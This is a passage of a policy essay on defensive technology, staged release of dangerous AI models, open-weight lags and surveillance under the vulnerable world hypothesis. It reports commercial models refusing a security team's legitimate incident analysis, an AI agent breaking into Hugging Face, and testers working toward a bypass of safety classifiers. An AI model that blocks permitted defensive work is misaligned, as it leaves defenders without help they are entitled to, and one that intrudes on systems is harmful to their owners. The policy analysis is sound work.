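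Research meant for defense can also help attackers or cause harm by accident. Tools that find flaws, for example, help attackers too, and scientists who make a virus more dangerous in order to prepare for it may let it escape. Buterin suspects that this kind of virus research may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic. He is also wary of military technology, even when the immediate cause is good. He says that people who began working on weapons to help defend Ukraine saw a very different war in Gaza a year later.

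The label is also easy to abuse. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that people in the Ethereum community often respond to his essays by describing whatever they were already doing as part of his vision. An AI company could call almost any new model defensive. Buterin's own list of defenses includes connecting brains to computers, which he supports partly to help people keep up with AI. He admits that this technology could read and alter people's minds, so it is at least doubtful that it belongs on the list.

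He replies that the distinction is useful despite unclear cases, just as ideas like freedom and the rule of law are. This is convincing for some technologies. Air filters are hard to use to hurt anyone, and so is equipment that lets a village grow its own food when supply chains fail. Funders could start with those and look much more closely at research that also helps attackers. But the harmless defenses are mostly physical, while AI is likely to help most with software and biological design, where the same knowledge often helps both attackers and defenders.

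Defenders can also be slow to adopt what already exists. Buterin complained in 2024 that everybody agreed "in theoryland" on the value of cleaner indoor air, but few rooms had the equipment. Public interest in COVID-19 had collapsed in 2022, and work on better vaccines had stalled. The organizations that left known software flaws open for months had the same problem, so inventing a defense may be easier than getting people to use it.

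One remedy is to make protection automatic. Buterin thinks web browsers and digital wallets should include scam warnings by default, because the people who most need the warnings are unlikely to install them. Good ventilation similarly protects a building's visitors even if they never think about it. But automatic protection gives more power to whoever chooses the defaults, so it works best when people can see what the software does and switch to a different version.

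### Money and results by late 2026

The market tends to underfund protection because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Suppose a filter costs a building's owner $300 and prevents $1,000 worth of illness, but only $100 of that benefit goes to the owner. The filter is worth buying overall, but the owner loses $200 by buying it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, makes this point about safety and security in general, and notes that Buterin's first essay left open how to correct the market.

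Buterin's insistence on openness makes the problem worse, as he admits. A company that publishes its designs and controls no essential part of the system has fewer ways to charge for it. Buterin has worked on several methods of funding such projects. Under one of these, quadratic funding, a central fund adds to individual donations and gives more to projects with many supporters. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. It therefore receives $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. In practice the fund scales the amounts down to fit its budget.

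The formula measures how many people support a project, not whether it protects anybody. Buterin observes that a fully neutral version would fund both sides of a war. Many participants hated his proposal to let people pay to reduce a project's funding. Critics also say the method becomes a popularity contest, in which well-known applications do better than the obscure software they depend on.

In deep funding, his more recent method, jurors answer easier questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models estimate the remaining comparisons, and the fund uses the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers. This might help find neglected projects. But the method still measures a project's contribution to other projects, so somebody has to decide which outcomes count as defense.

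The largest sum connected with d/acc came about by accident, two years before Buterin coined the name. In 2021, he gave an Indian COVID-19 relief fund a large quantity of Shiba Inu tokens, a joke cryptocurrency that others had sent him. He expected the fund to get at most $25 million for them, but it got $470 million. The fund spent more than half on the pandemic response and India's medical infrastructure. Another part went to Balvi, which funds open-source work against airborne disease.

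Balvi has paid for research on far-ultraviolet light, air filters and monitors in India, Sri Lanka and the United States, cheap rapid tests, masks, vaccine projects and a system that looks for signs of outbreaks in public data. This fits d/acc well, since most of these tools work whoever the attacker is. But a list of projects doesn't show how many infections they have prevented, and a movement against central control is fragile when it owes so much to one donor's windfall.

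Private investors have joined on a smaller scale. In 2024, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First opened a program for defensive companies. It paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. That amount can start a software company but is too little to take a vaccine through trials.

In January 2025, Buterin reported that d/acc had made progress on open-source vaccines, medical imaging and ways to verify people online without revealing who they are. But he conceded that the leading projects in most of the fields he cares about, including vaccines, were still proprietary.

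In 2026, Gitcoin, an organization that runs quadratic funding rounds, was still working out what belonged to the d/acc movement. It published a map of systems already in use that fit d/acc's principles. The map is useful for finding gaps, but its length doesn't measure d/acc's success, because a system can fit the principles without the program having contributed to it. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, published on Gitcoin's site, Owocki (2026) wrote that d/acc "has a funding problem" and called for better ways to identify which projects reduce harm.

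The clearest measured result of any recent defensive program came from outside d/acc, when Anthropic's partners found thousands of serious software flaws within about two months. Anthropic chose the partners and kept control of the model, so the program meets the condition about speed much better than the one about independence. The program with the best evidence of protecting people therefore leaves them dependent on its provider. This doesn't prove that centralized defense works better, since many of d/acc's projects address slower problems.

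### If attack keeps its advantage

Bostrom points out that differential technological development can change the order in which inventions arrive but not what is ultimately possible. More money would not remove this limit. Suppose people eventually reach technological maturity, meaning they have developed nearly every capability that can be developed. If destruction still has the advantage then, speeding up defense will have provided only temporary safety.

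Defense can improve a great deal and still fall behind. If years of work cut the cost of stopping an attack from $10,000 to $1,000, while the cost of the attack falls from $100 to $1, defense becomes ten times cheaper but goes from costing 100 times as much as the attack to 1,000 times as much. A program that counted only new defensive inventions would still report steady progress.

Buterin has argued that strong defenses in some areas can compensate for an attacker's advantage in another. Cannons, for example, made castles obsolete but did not clearly give attackers the advantage in war as a whole. This argument is plausible when an attack requires several steps. Someone who wants to use AI to seize power might have to break into computers, deceive people and obtain weapons, and a strong defense against any one of these could stop him. The argument is much less plausible for a pathogen that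 an attacker can make and release without breaking into anything, because computer security does not prevent infection.

He also suggests longer-term escapes, such as self-sufficient settlements on other planets, or human minds that run on computers and have backups. Settlements might save humanity from extinction, but they would not protect the billions of people still on Earth. Backups would help defenders more, if they are possible, but people would then depend on whoever runs the computers.

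Nobody knows whether attack or defense will have the advantage at technological maturity, so Bostrom's point is no reason to give up on defense. Temporary safety can last for generations, and people could use the time to build institutions they trust. But if attack keeps its advantage for some weapon, better defenses will only reduce the number of deaths, and people will have to limit who can get the weapon for as long as anyone knows how to make it.

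## Deciding who gets the capability, and when

A developer with a dangerous AI model can limit access to it without shutting everybody out. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares four choices:

- Controlled access: the developer keeps the model on its own machines and decides who may use it.
- A defender-first window: selected defenders get the model early, and the developer publishes the weights later.
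- Open weights with safeguards: anyone can download the model at once, but the developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests.
- Open weights with few restrictions: anyone can download a model that refuses very little.

Commey thinks safeguards can be worth including in an openly released model, even though skilled users can strip them out after downloading it, because they stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. But safeguards also obstruct defenders, whose requests often look like an attacker's. Whether to include them depends on how much misuse they deter and how much defensive work they slow down.

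### Who has to wait

Withholding a model protects the public only if it delays the right people, so Commey works out the delay separately for three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries, train their own model on the restricted model's answers, or switch to a foreign one. Opportunistic adversaries have few such options and misuse whatever is easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many independent maintainers and organizations that protect software, and they often can't find a substitute as quickly as a state agency can.

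Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a constant rate. If the rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). His baseline rates, which are illustrative rather than measured, are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, giving average waits of about 13 and 17 months. At these rates, adversaries usually find a substitute first, but defenders do so 42 percent of the time.

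Commey compares the two groups over the long run by adding up the time each has the capability, giving later years less weight. With a discount rate r, the total for a group that finds substitutes at rate λ is λ / (r(λ + r)), which rises with λ. Restriction therefore gives adversaries more access time than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. At his discount rate of 0.35 a year, adversaries get the equivalent of 2.09 years and defenders 1.90.

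Even so, the developer shouldn't necessarily publish the model, because publishing it would help some people much more than others. After a year of restriction, sophisticated adversaries have a 61 percent chance of having a substitute anyway, so an immediate release would have added only about 39 percent of the capability's value for them by then. It would have added about 50 percent for defenders and nearly all of the value for opportunists who had no way of finding a substitute.

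The defenders' larger gain depends on the assumptions. These figures assume that the AI model is equally useful to both groups, but in Commey's baseline it is somewhat more useful to adversaries, which changes the gains to 0.43 and 0.47. Different rates of finding substitutes can reverse the result. If defenders found them at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, defenders would gain 0.22 from release and adversaries 0.82. A developer might create similar rates by giving defenders access quickly and guarding its weights well.

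Much depends on what opportunists could do with the capability. Most of the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to end civilization, are probably opportunists, since few of them command the resources of a state. If the AI model finds software flaws, giving it to opportunists would mostly lead to more theft and extortion. If it helps people make a contagious pathogen, one opportunist could start an epidemic, and the benefit to defenders would do little to offset that harm when they need years to turn the capability into protection.

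Withholding a model doesn't weaken a government that already has an equivalent one, and it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey concludes that restriction is justified in that case only if the opportunistic misuse and permanent losses it prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

### The chance that a head start works

Suppose that a developer gives selected defenders a head start of w years. They have to turn the model into working protection before the window closes and before adversaries find a substitute. Call the defenders' rate m and the adversaries' rate a. The chance that defenders finish in a very short interval dt at time t is m × e^(−mt) × dt, and the chance that adversaries still have nothing at that time is e^(−at). Multiplying the two and adding up the results over the whole window gives the chance of success:

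(m / (m + a)) × (1 − e^(−(m + a)w))

Here m / (m + a) is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries in a race with no deadline. The rest of the formula is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

If defenders take six months on average (m = 2), adversaries find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate (a = 0.95) and the window lasts half a year, the defenders' chance of finishing first is 0.68 × 0.77, or about 52 percent. Adversaries find a substitute first in 25 percent of cases, and neither side finishes before the window closes in the remaining 23 percent. The table gives the defenders' chance of success for other windows and defender speeds, with the same adversary rate.

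| Defenders' average time | 3-month window | 6-month window | 1-year window | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10% | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| 6 months | 35% | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 3 months | 57% | 74% | 80% | 81% |

Doubling the head start raises the chance of success from 52 to 64 percent, but doubling defenders' speed raises it to 74 percent. If defenders are slow, even an unlimited head start fails about two times in three. Commey therefore wants developers to tie the public release to milestones, such as tested fixes and protected open-source software, and to help organizations that couldn't otherwise install the fixes.

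The formula uses a single finishing time for all the defenders. In practice, a large bank may finish in a week while a town council never starts, so a developer also has to ask how many of the people at risk the selected defenders can protect.

### Which choice comes out best

Commey scores each choice by its benefits minus its harms, including a one-time penalty for irreversible releases. At his baseline values, the defender-first window scores −1.07, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards at −1.11. Controlled access scores −1.46, and open weights with few restrictions score −1.96. The highest-scoring window lasts 1.72 years, but he only considered windows of up to two years and warns against treating this length as a recommendation.

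He then varied 13 of the inputs together and compared the choices at 2,048 combinations of values. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8 percent.

These shares give unrealistic combinations the same weight as realistic ones, so they are not probabilities. They also depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. With narrower ranges, controlled access wins only 7.7 percent of the time. With wider ones, it wins 32.3 percent of the time, almost level with the 33.4 percent for open weights with safeguards.

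The winning policy varies with the inputs. Controlled access wins 2.5 percent of the time in the quarter of the range with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most. Open weights with safeguards win 26.8 percent of the time where extra defenders add little protection and 60.4 percent where they add the most. Someone deciding about a particular AI model should therefore put most effort into estimating how many opportunists it would arm and how much protection a wider group of defenders would add.

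Commey leaves out some important possibilities. He assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but a leak or a foreign release could give both groups the capability on the same day. He also assumes that selected defenders never leak the AI model and that a substitute is either fully adequate or useless. Users have to supply their own figure for the harm a catastrophe would cause, so his results can't be used to estimate how bad an engineered epidemic would be.

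For people who care about domination, the largest gap is that Commey gives dependence on the developer no term of its own. He includes it with privacy, competition and other things in a general benefit that he assigns to each choice. He varies the size of these benefits but never their order, so open weights always have a larger benefit than controlled access.

Nobody has yet measured the rates. Commey lists six unknown quantities, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute, how long defenders take to build working protection once they have access, and how much harm would come from attackers who would lack the capability without a public release.

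### Project Glasswing as a test

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview gives some evidence about how quickly defenders can act. The company announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, with eleven outside launch partners, including Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic argued that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely.

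The group that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organizations. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such partners is a sensible way to protect many people with few invitations, but smaller organizations benefit only when a partner fixes software they use. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, but about 200 organizations had them.

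Some partners fixed their own software quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, fell behind. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to them, and they had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

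The backlog then grew. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws on November 2. The ledger listed only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the same figure.

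The comparison exaggerates the failure because Anthropic checks most findings before reporting them, and maintainers can't fix a flaw nobody has told them about. The ledger also seems to miss some fixes, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. A later count is better, though still low. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic's disclosure program covered 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects by the end of November, and the company had confirmed fixes for 629, or about one in eight.

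We can use this to estimate m roughly. One in eight of the 5,087 flaws had been fixed by the end of November. If maintainers had learned of them all in April, m would be about 0.2 a year. Many reports came later, so the true rate is probably higher. Even at 0.4 a year, a six-month window would have only a 15 percent chance of success against Commey's baseline adversaries, and users would still have to install the fixes.

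Companies that own their code can move much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. So a developer that wants to protect people may achieve more by paying maintainers to fix flaws than by giving them a better tool for finding flaws.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined how much better the restricted model, Mythos Preview, was at finding flaws and at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months, but its advantage in finding flaws was unclear. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 level, but the partners were also searching with up to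 $100 million of free credits. In curl, a data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

If Epoch AI is right, holding the model back cost the excluded defenders less than it might seem, because they could already find many flaws with public models. It also kept attackers from the skill that had improved most. (Defenders do have some use for exploits, since a working one proves that a flaw is real and spares a maintainer from investigating a false alarm.)

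### General release and the people left out

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and said its safeguards were now strong enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from giving a handful of organizations access to releasing a public version in less than three months.

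The safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal way around the safeguards, although the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress toward one in a brief test. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

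Anthropic did not publish the weights, so this was wider controlled access, not the public release that ends a window in Commey's comparison. The company could still withdraw the model from everyone, and did so three days later.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company had to disable the models for every customer to comply, and that the order gave no details of the security concern. Fortune (2026) reported that access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls.

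Woodward and Rogoyski object that the suspension gave allied countries no notice, and that those countries' companies and public bodies had no contract terms to rely on. Even if someone can hold the company or the government to account for such decisions, foreign hospitals and ministries had no say in this one. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states that don't host a leading AI developer to negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models in reserve and share computing capacity with their neighbors.

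A model that is working normally can also shut out defenders. In July, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey recounts that the company's security team asked commercial AI models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

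This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders in an emergency. But OpenAI later identified one of its own unreleased research models as the main source of the intrusion, so keeping a model private doesn't guarantee it is harmless. Hugging Face recommended that providers keep their safeguards and that defenders have their own vetted model ready as a backup. The backup wouldn't have to be public. Commey also suggests an emergency mode for identified responders that records everything they do.

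Anthropic has since refined its restrictions. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October the company merged Glasswing with a verification program for security professionals, creating three levels of access. The change helps qualified people outside the original list, but not a clinic that has nobody to apply.

### How far behind open models are

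A developer can hold back only its own model, so a restriction loses much of its value once somebody else publishes an equally capable one. Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was three months behind the best closed model available to the public. He put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

The gap in cybersecurity seems to be larger. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. Epoch AI's estimate in October was six to seven months. The two organizations measure the gap differently, so the later figure doesn't show that it has widened again.

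A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an earlier version of the leading open model. As Woodward and Rogoyski report, the testers gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs inside a web browser. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's own choosing, which Kimi K3 never did and the best closed models did for about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. A success rate of one in ten may still be enough for a criminal who can keep trying.

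The lag also differs between users. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips, which a state agency can afford and a small hospital can't. Smaller models cost much less to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. Attackers don't always need the best model, and those behind the autumn 2026 attacks often used cheap open ones.

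If sophisticated adversaries get a substitute after six months on average, a is 2 instead of 0.95. That lowers the chance of success for the six-month window in the earlier example from 52 percent to 43 percent. An open release would at least give excluded defenders the same model at the same time, if they could run it.

### Adapting in time or preventing the spread

In 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that societies use "adaptation buffers", the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability, to prepare. She thinks this is more realistic and less authoritarian than nonproliferation, which would try to keep dangerous people from ever getting the capability. An AI capability becomes cheaper to reproduce over time, so a government trying to contain it indefinitely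 would have to control more and more ordinary computers.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They want societies to reduce the harm a capability does at a given level of diffusion. They describe this as a complement to restriction, so someone can accept their argument and still want a developer to hold a model back.

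*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the opposing case. They compare advanced AI to nuclear technology and want governments to keep its most dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors such as terrorists. Governments would track advanced AI chips, help developers protect model weights from theft, and ensure models have safeguards against misuse. They also propose that rival states deter one another from seeking sole control of the most powerful AI. A state that tried could expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or strikes on its data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

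The reason for treating governments and terrorists differently fits what the philosopher Schmidt says about responsive control. A government has data centers and cities to lose, so a threat can restrain it, while a terrorist who doesn't mind dying has to be stopped from getting the weapon. Sabotage also has an advantage over nuclear retaliation, since it could end a dangerous project before anyone has used the result. But only a few states could carry it out. Everyone else would depend on those states to judge correctly which projects were dangerous, and a mistaken strike could start a war.

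An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the nuclear comparison leaves out what nonproliferation has required: a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Nonproliferation was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and can't be copied. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but they are a bottleneck mainly for training a model. Commey notes that American chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

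The two sides disagree more about the next ten years than about the next six months. A buffer exists only because somebody holds the capability back or others haven't caught up, so Toner's plan benefits from chip controls and good security at AI companies. Supporters of nonproliferation can accept that most restrictions will eventually fail and still value the delay. The two sides disagree about how much intrusion to accept if the buffer runs out before the defenses are ready.

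For software flaws, that situation should be avoidable. A maintainer with enough staff can fix a serious flaw in about two weeks, so a six-month lag leaves time for many repairs if somebody pays for the work. A defender-first window followed by wider access with safeguards is a reasonable policy, and the developer should extend the window if fixes are not reaching users. Commey also recommends reconsidering the decision whenever a comparable foreign model appears, the cost of running such models drops sharply, or users find a way to remove the safeguards.

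For AI that substantially helps people make contagious pathogens, six months is far too short, and opportunists would get a published model on the first day. It is better to control access, with no planned release date, and give vetted researchers the parts they need for medicine.

That policy will probably fail eventually, through theft or because another developer publishes a similar model. In biology, unlike in software, an attacker would still need physical materials. A company that makes DNA can refuse an order from somebody who has downloaded the model, and governments could use the buffer to require every supplier to screen orders.

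## Checking the power of those who restrict and monitor

Controlled access leaves a dangerous AI model with only a few people, and someone has to enforce the restriction. If a copy leaks, the authorities may have to search private computers for it. If a lone attacker could start an epidemic from a home laboratory, the authorities may want to watch everyone who could be building such a laboratory.

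### Watching everyone

Bostrom describes what this might look like in a vignette called "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI interprets the video and sound in real time, including what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts, and AI and human supervisors watch the officers.

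The names suggest that Bostrom doesn't expect readers to like this, but he thinks it may soon be affordable. Monitoring everyone on Earth at about $140 per person per year would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year, less than half of what governments spend on their armed forces. If the system worked as intended, it might save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

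Ordinary policing can't do the same job against a Type-1 danger such as easy nukes, because the apocalyptic residual doesn't fear punishment and the materials may be everywhere. Somebody has to stop the attacker beforehand. Bostrom adds that governments may have only days or hours to respond after a laboratory publishes a result and a blogger explains how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. A surveillance system takes years to build, so it would have to exist already.

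One country can't protect itself this way, since a pathogen from a country without surveillance would still cross the border. Bostrom therefore thinks that protection against the full range of dangerous inventions also requires global governance strong enough to make every state take part. If a single release could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates. Strong global governance would also deal with the safe first strike by forbidding every state to use the weapon and sending inspectors. Under his hypothesis, one dominant superpower could provide this governance, though a republican would call that superpower a master.

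For most of the paper, Bostrom says almost nothing about the difficulties and dangers of stronger policing and global governance. He explains that they are already well known and that his silence doesn't mean they are minor. Near the end, he warns that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, a majority could impose its views on everybody, and a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He concludes only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability.

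The system would also make mistakes. If the AI wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 each day, officers would have to deal with 80,000 false alarms a day. They could handle that if an alarm led only to a question. But Bostrom expects that after attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, or one in every million people, that would mean locking up 800,000 innocent people.

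### Whether the watcher would make the world safer

Maxwell Tabarrok, who doubted that new technology changes the offense-defense balance much, thinks a panopticon would do more harm than good even if preventing catastrophe were all that mattered. He mainly argues that a state with the power to prevent a disaster won't necessarily do so. For example, economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, but most governments keep paying them because a small, active group benefits. A state that watched everyone could stay rich and powerful without stopping epidemics, and might even start one to protect its position.

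History partly supports him. After Szilard and Einstein warned the US government about nuclear chain reactions, it built atomic bombs as quickly as it could and used them on two cities. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous program to make them.

Tabarrok also argues that surveillance isn't the only answer to a cheap pathogen, because vaccines or masks might be even cheaper. He and Bostrom are partly discussing different cases, since a pathogen that cheap masks could stop would not devastate civilization by default, and so would not be a technology that Bostrom thinks requires mass surveillance. They do disagree about how likely such a technology is, and whether anyone could trust a state with that much power to use it as promised.

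In *Existential Security: Safeguarding Humanity or Globalising Power?* (2023), the international relations scholars Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry are wary of making humanity's survival a matter of security policy. Once leaders present a danger as a threat to everyone's existence, extreme measures against it become easier to justify. Somebody also has to decide, on humanity's behalf, what counts as such a threat. That would probably be a powerful state, which might see its rivals as the threat and make war more likely.

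Suppose that without the panopticon there is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and that the panopticon cuts this to 0.1 percent but adds a 1 percent chance each year that a tyrant captures it permanently. Over fifty years, the chance of catastrophe falls from 39 percent to 5 percent, but the chance of permanent tyranny rises to about 39 percent. Nobody knows the real rates, but a system can work as its designers intended and still do more harm than good, especially since a tyrant could use the tags to track anyone organizing a revolt.

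Bostrom's partial reply is that if surveillance on this scale is coming anyway, a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built by frightened leaders in a crisis. That could be true, but every government that builds such a system will probably claim that it was careful.

### Surveillance that nobody is using

A republican would object to the panopticon even if nobody ever abused it, because its officers could listen to any conversation and arrest the speaker. A woman who criticizes the government at dinner and goes unpunished is lucky in her officers, as a slave may be lucky in his master. Bostrom expects that people who believe they are always being recorded may become guarded and conventional. To a republican, that caution is only a symptom of domination, and people would still be dominated if they forgot about the tags and spoke freely.

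A surveillance system can be dangerous even while it is switched off. Bostrom considers building one in advance and leaving most of it unused until an emergency, and he quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez. Sanchez imagines a law that puts cameras in every home, which the police turn on only with a warrant and use scrupulously for years. He fears that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the hands of anyone who panicked, meant harm or trusted their own judgment too much. Bostrom calls it "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key.

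The power an unused camera gives over a household depends on who can turn it on. A police officer who can turn it on from his desk whenever he likes has a lot of power over the people who live there. He has much less if the camera won't work without the approval of a judge who can refuse him. Bostrom suggests building this kind of limit into the system, so that it works only if several independent parties consent, and each party sees only the information it needs. This would be a real improvement, but a government that appoints all the parties, or employs the engineers who can remove the limit, would still have most of its original power.

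### Strong police and mutual restraint

Schmidt faces a smaller version of this problem when he compares gun laws. A government that bans private guns and arms its police creates an inequality of power, which republicans usually distrust. He accepts the police's advantage as long as citizens properly control it. An officer who shoots someone, for example, should have to answer to people outside the police. Schmidt warns that without such control, the state becomes the dominator. The state is harder to escape than an armed neighbor, because someone abused by the police can't rely on them for protection.

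His condition becomes harder to meet as the state's weapons get stronger. A large enough crowd can overwhelm police with pistols, so even badly controlled officers have some reason to be careful. The same crowd could do little against an agency with the sole ability to break into any computer in the country.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that republican thinkers have long feared both anarchy, where nobody restrains violence, and hierarchy, where a ruler restrains everyone else and nobody restrains him. Hobbes accepted hierarchy as the way out of anarchy. Deudney's alternative is mutual restraint, in which the parties bind one another so that none can attack or rule the others. His main example is the United States from 1787 to the Civil War. The states gave up making war on each other but kept their own militias, and the Constitution divided the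 central government's power among branches that could block one another.

Deudney thinks that how much restraint people need depends on how much violence they can do to each other and how quickly. Villages on opposite sides of a mountain range can live in anarchy fairly safely. Nuclear missiles can cross the planet in half an hour, so he thinks states everywhere now need binding arms control. He also argues that these weapons have weakened restraint inside the states that own them, because a president with minutes to decide on a nuclear strike can't consult a legislature.

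Deudney's theory suggests that a cheap weapon of mass harm would worsen both dangers, by giving more people the means to attack and governments a reason to watch and command everyone. His American example also shows that mutual restraint can fail, since it did nothing for people enslaved under state law and ended in a war over slavery.

Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum worry more about anarchy. In *The Future of Violence* (2015), they argue that technology increasingly lets anyone attack anyone else from anywhere, so people need a state that can protect them. They reject the common view that more liberty means less security and vice versa. For instance, a woman who takes the subway at night because it has cameras and guards is freer as well as safer. Pettit's constitutional route rests on a similar idea. But the subway example shows only that liberty can depend on a capable state, and some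 very capable states have used cameras to find dissidents.

Nielsen has sketched a kind of surveillance whose limits people could verify. Cryptographers can design systems that reveal the answer to one question about some data and provably nothing else. Such a monitor might report that a laboratory was making part of a dangerous virus, without disclosing any of its other work. SecureDNA, a service that screens DNA orders, already does something similar. It compares an encrypted form of each order with an encrypted list of dangerous sequences, so it doesn't need to see what the customer is designing.

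A mathematical proof can't show that everything on the list is dangerous. If a government used the same technique to search people's messages for weapon designs, it could quietly add a banned pamphlet to the list, and the proof would still be valid. Somebody independent of the government would have to inspect the list.

Much narrower monitoring than the panopticon may be enough for now. Bostrom suggests tracking important biological materials and equipment, checking the staff of certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA instead of selling everyone the machines to make it. He warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may not work forever. But most people would not be monitored under them, and the companies and laboratories affected could challenge an official in court much more easily than a private person could.

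### Why AI makes an unchecked holder more dangerous

Tyrants have always needed helpers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that a government can't antagonize them too much. Bostrom notes that the leaders of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The coup still collapsed within days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

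Machines might not refuse orders, and a government with enough armed drones could do without many of its soldiers. AI could also replace most of the people who carry out surveillance. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and roughly twice as many informants for a population of 16 million. Bostrom's panopticon would need far fewer people to watch a population much more closely, because AI would do nearly all the monitoring.

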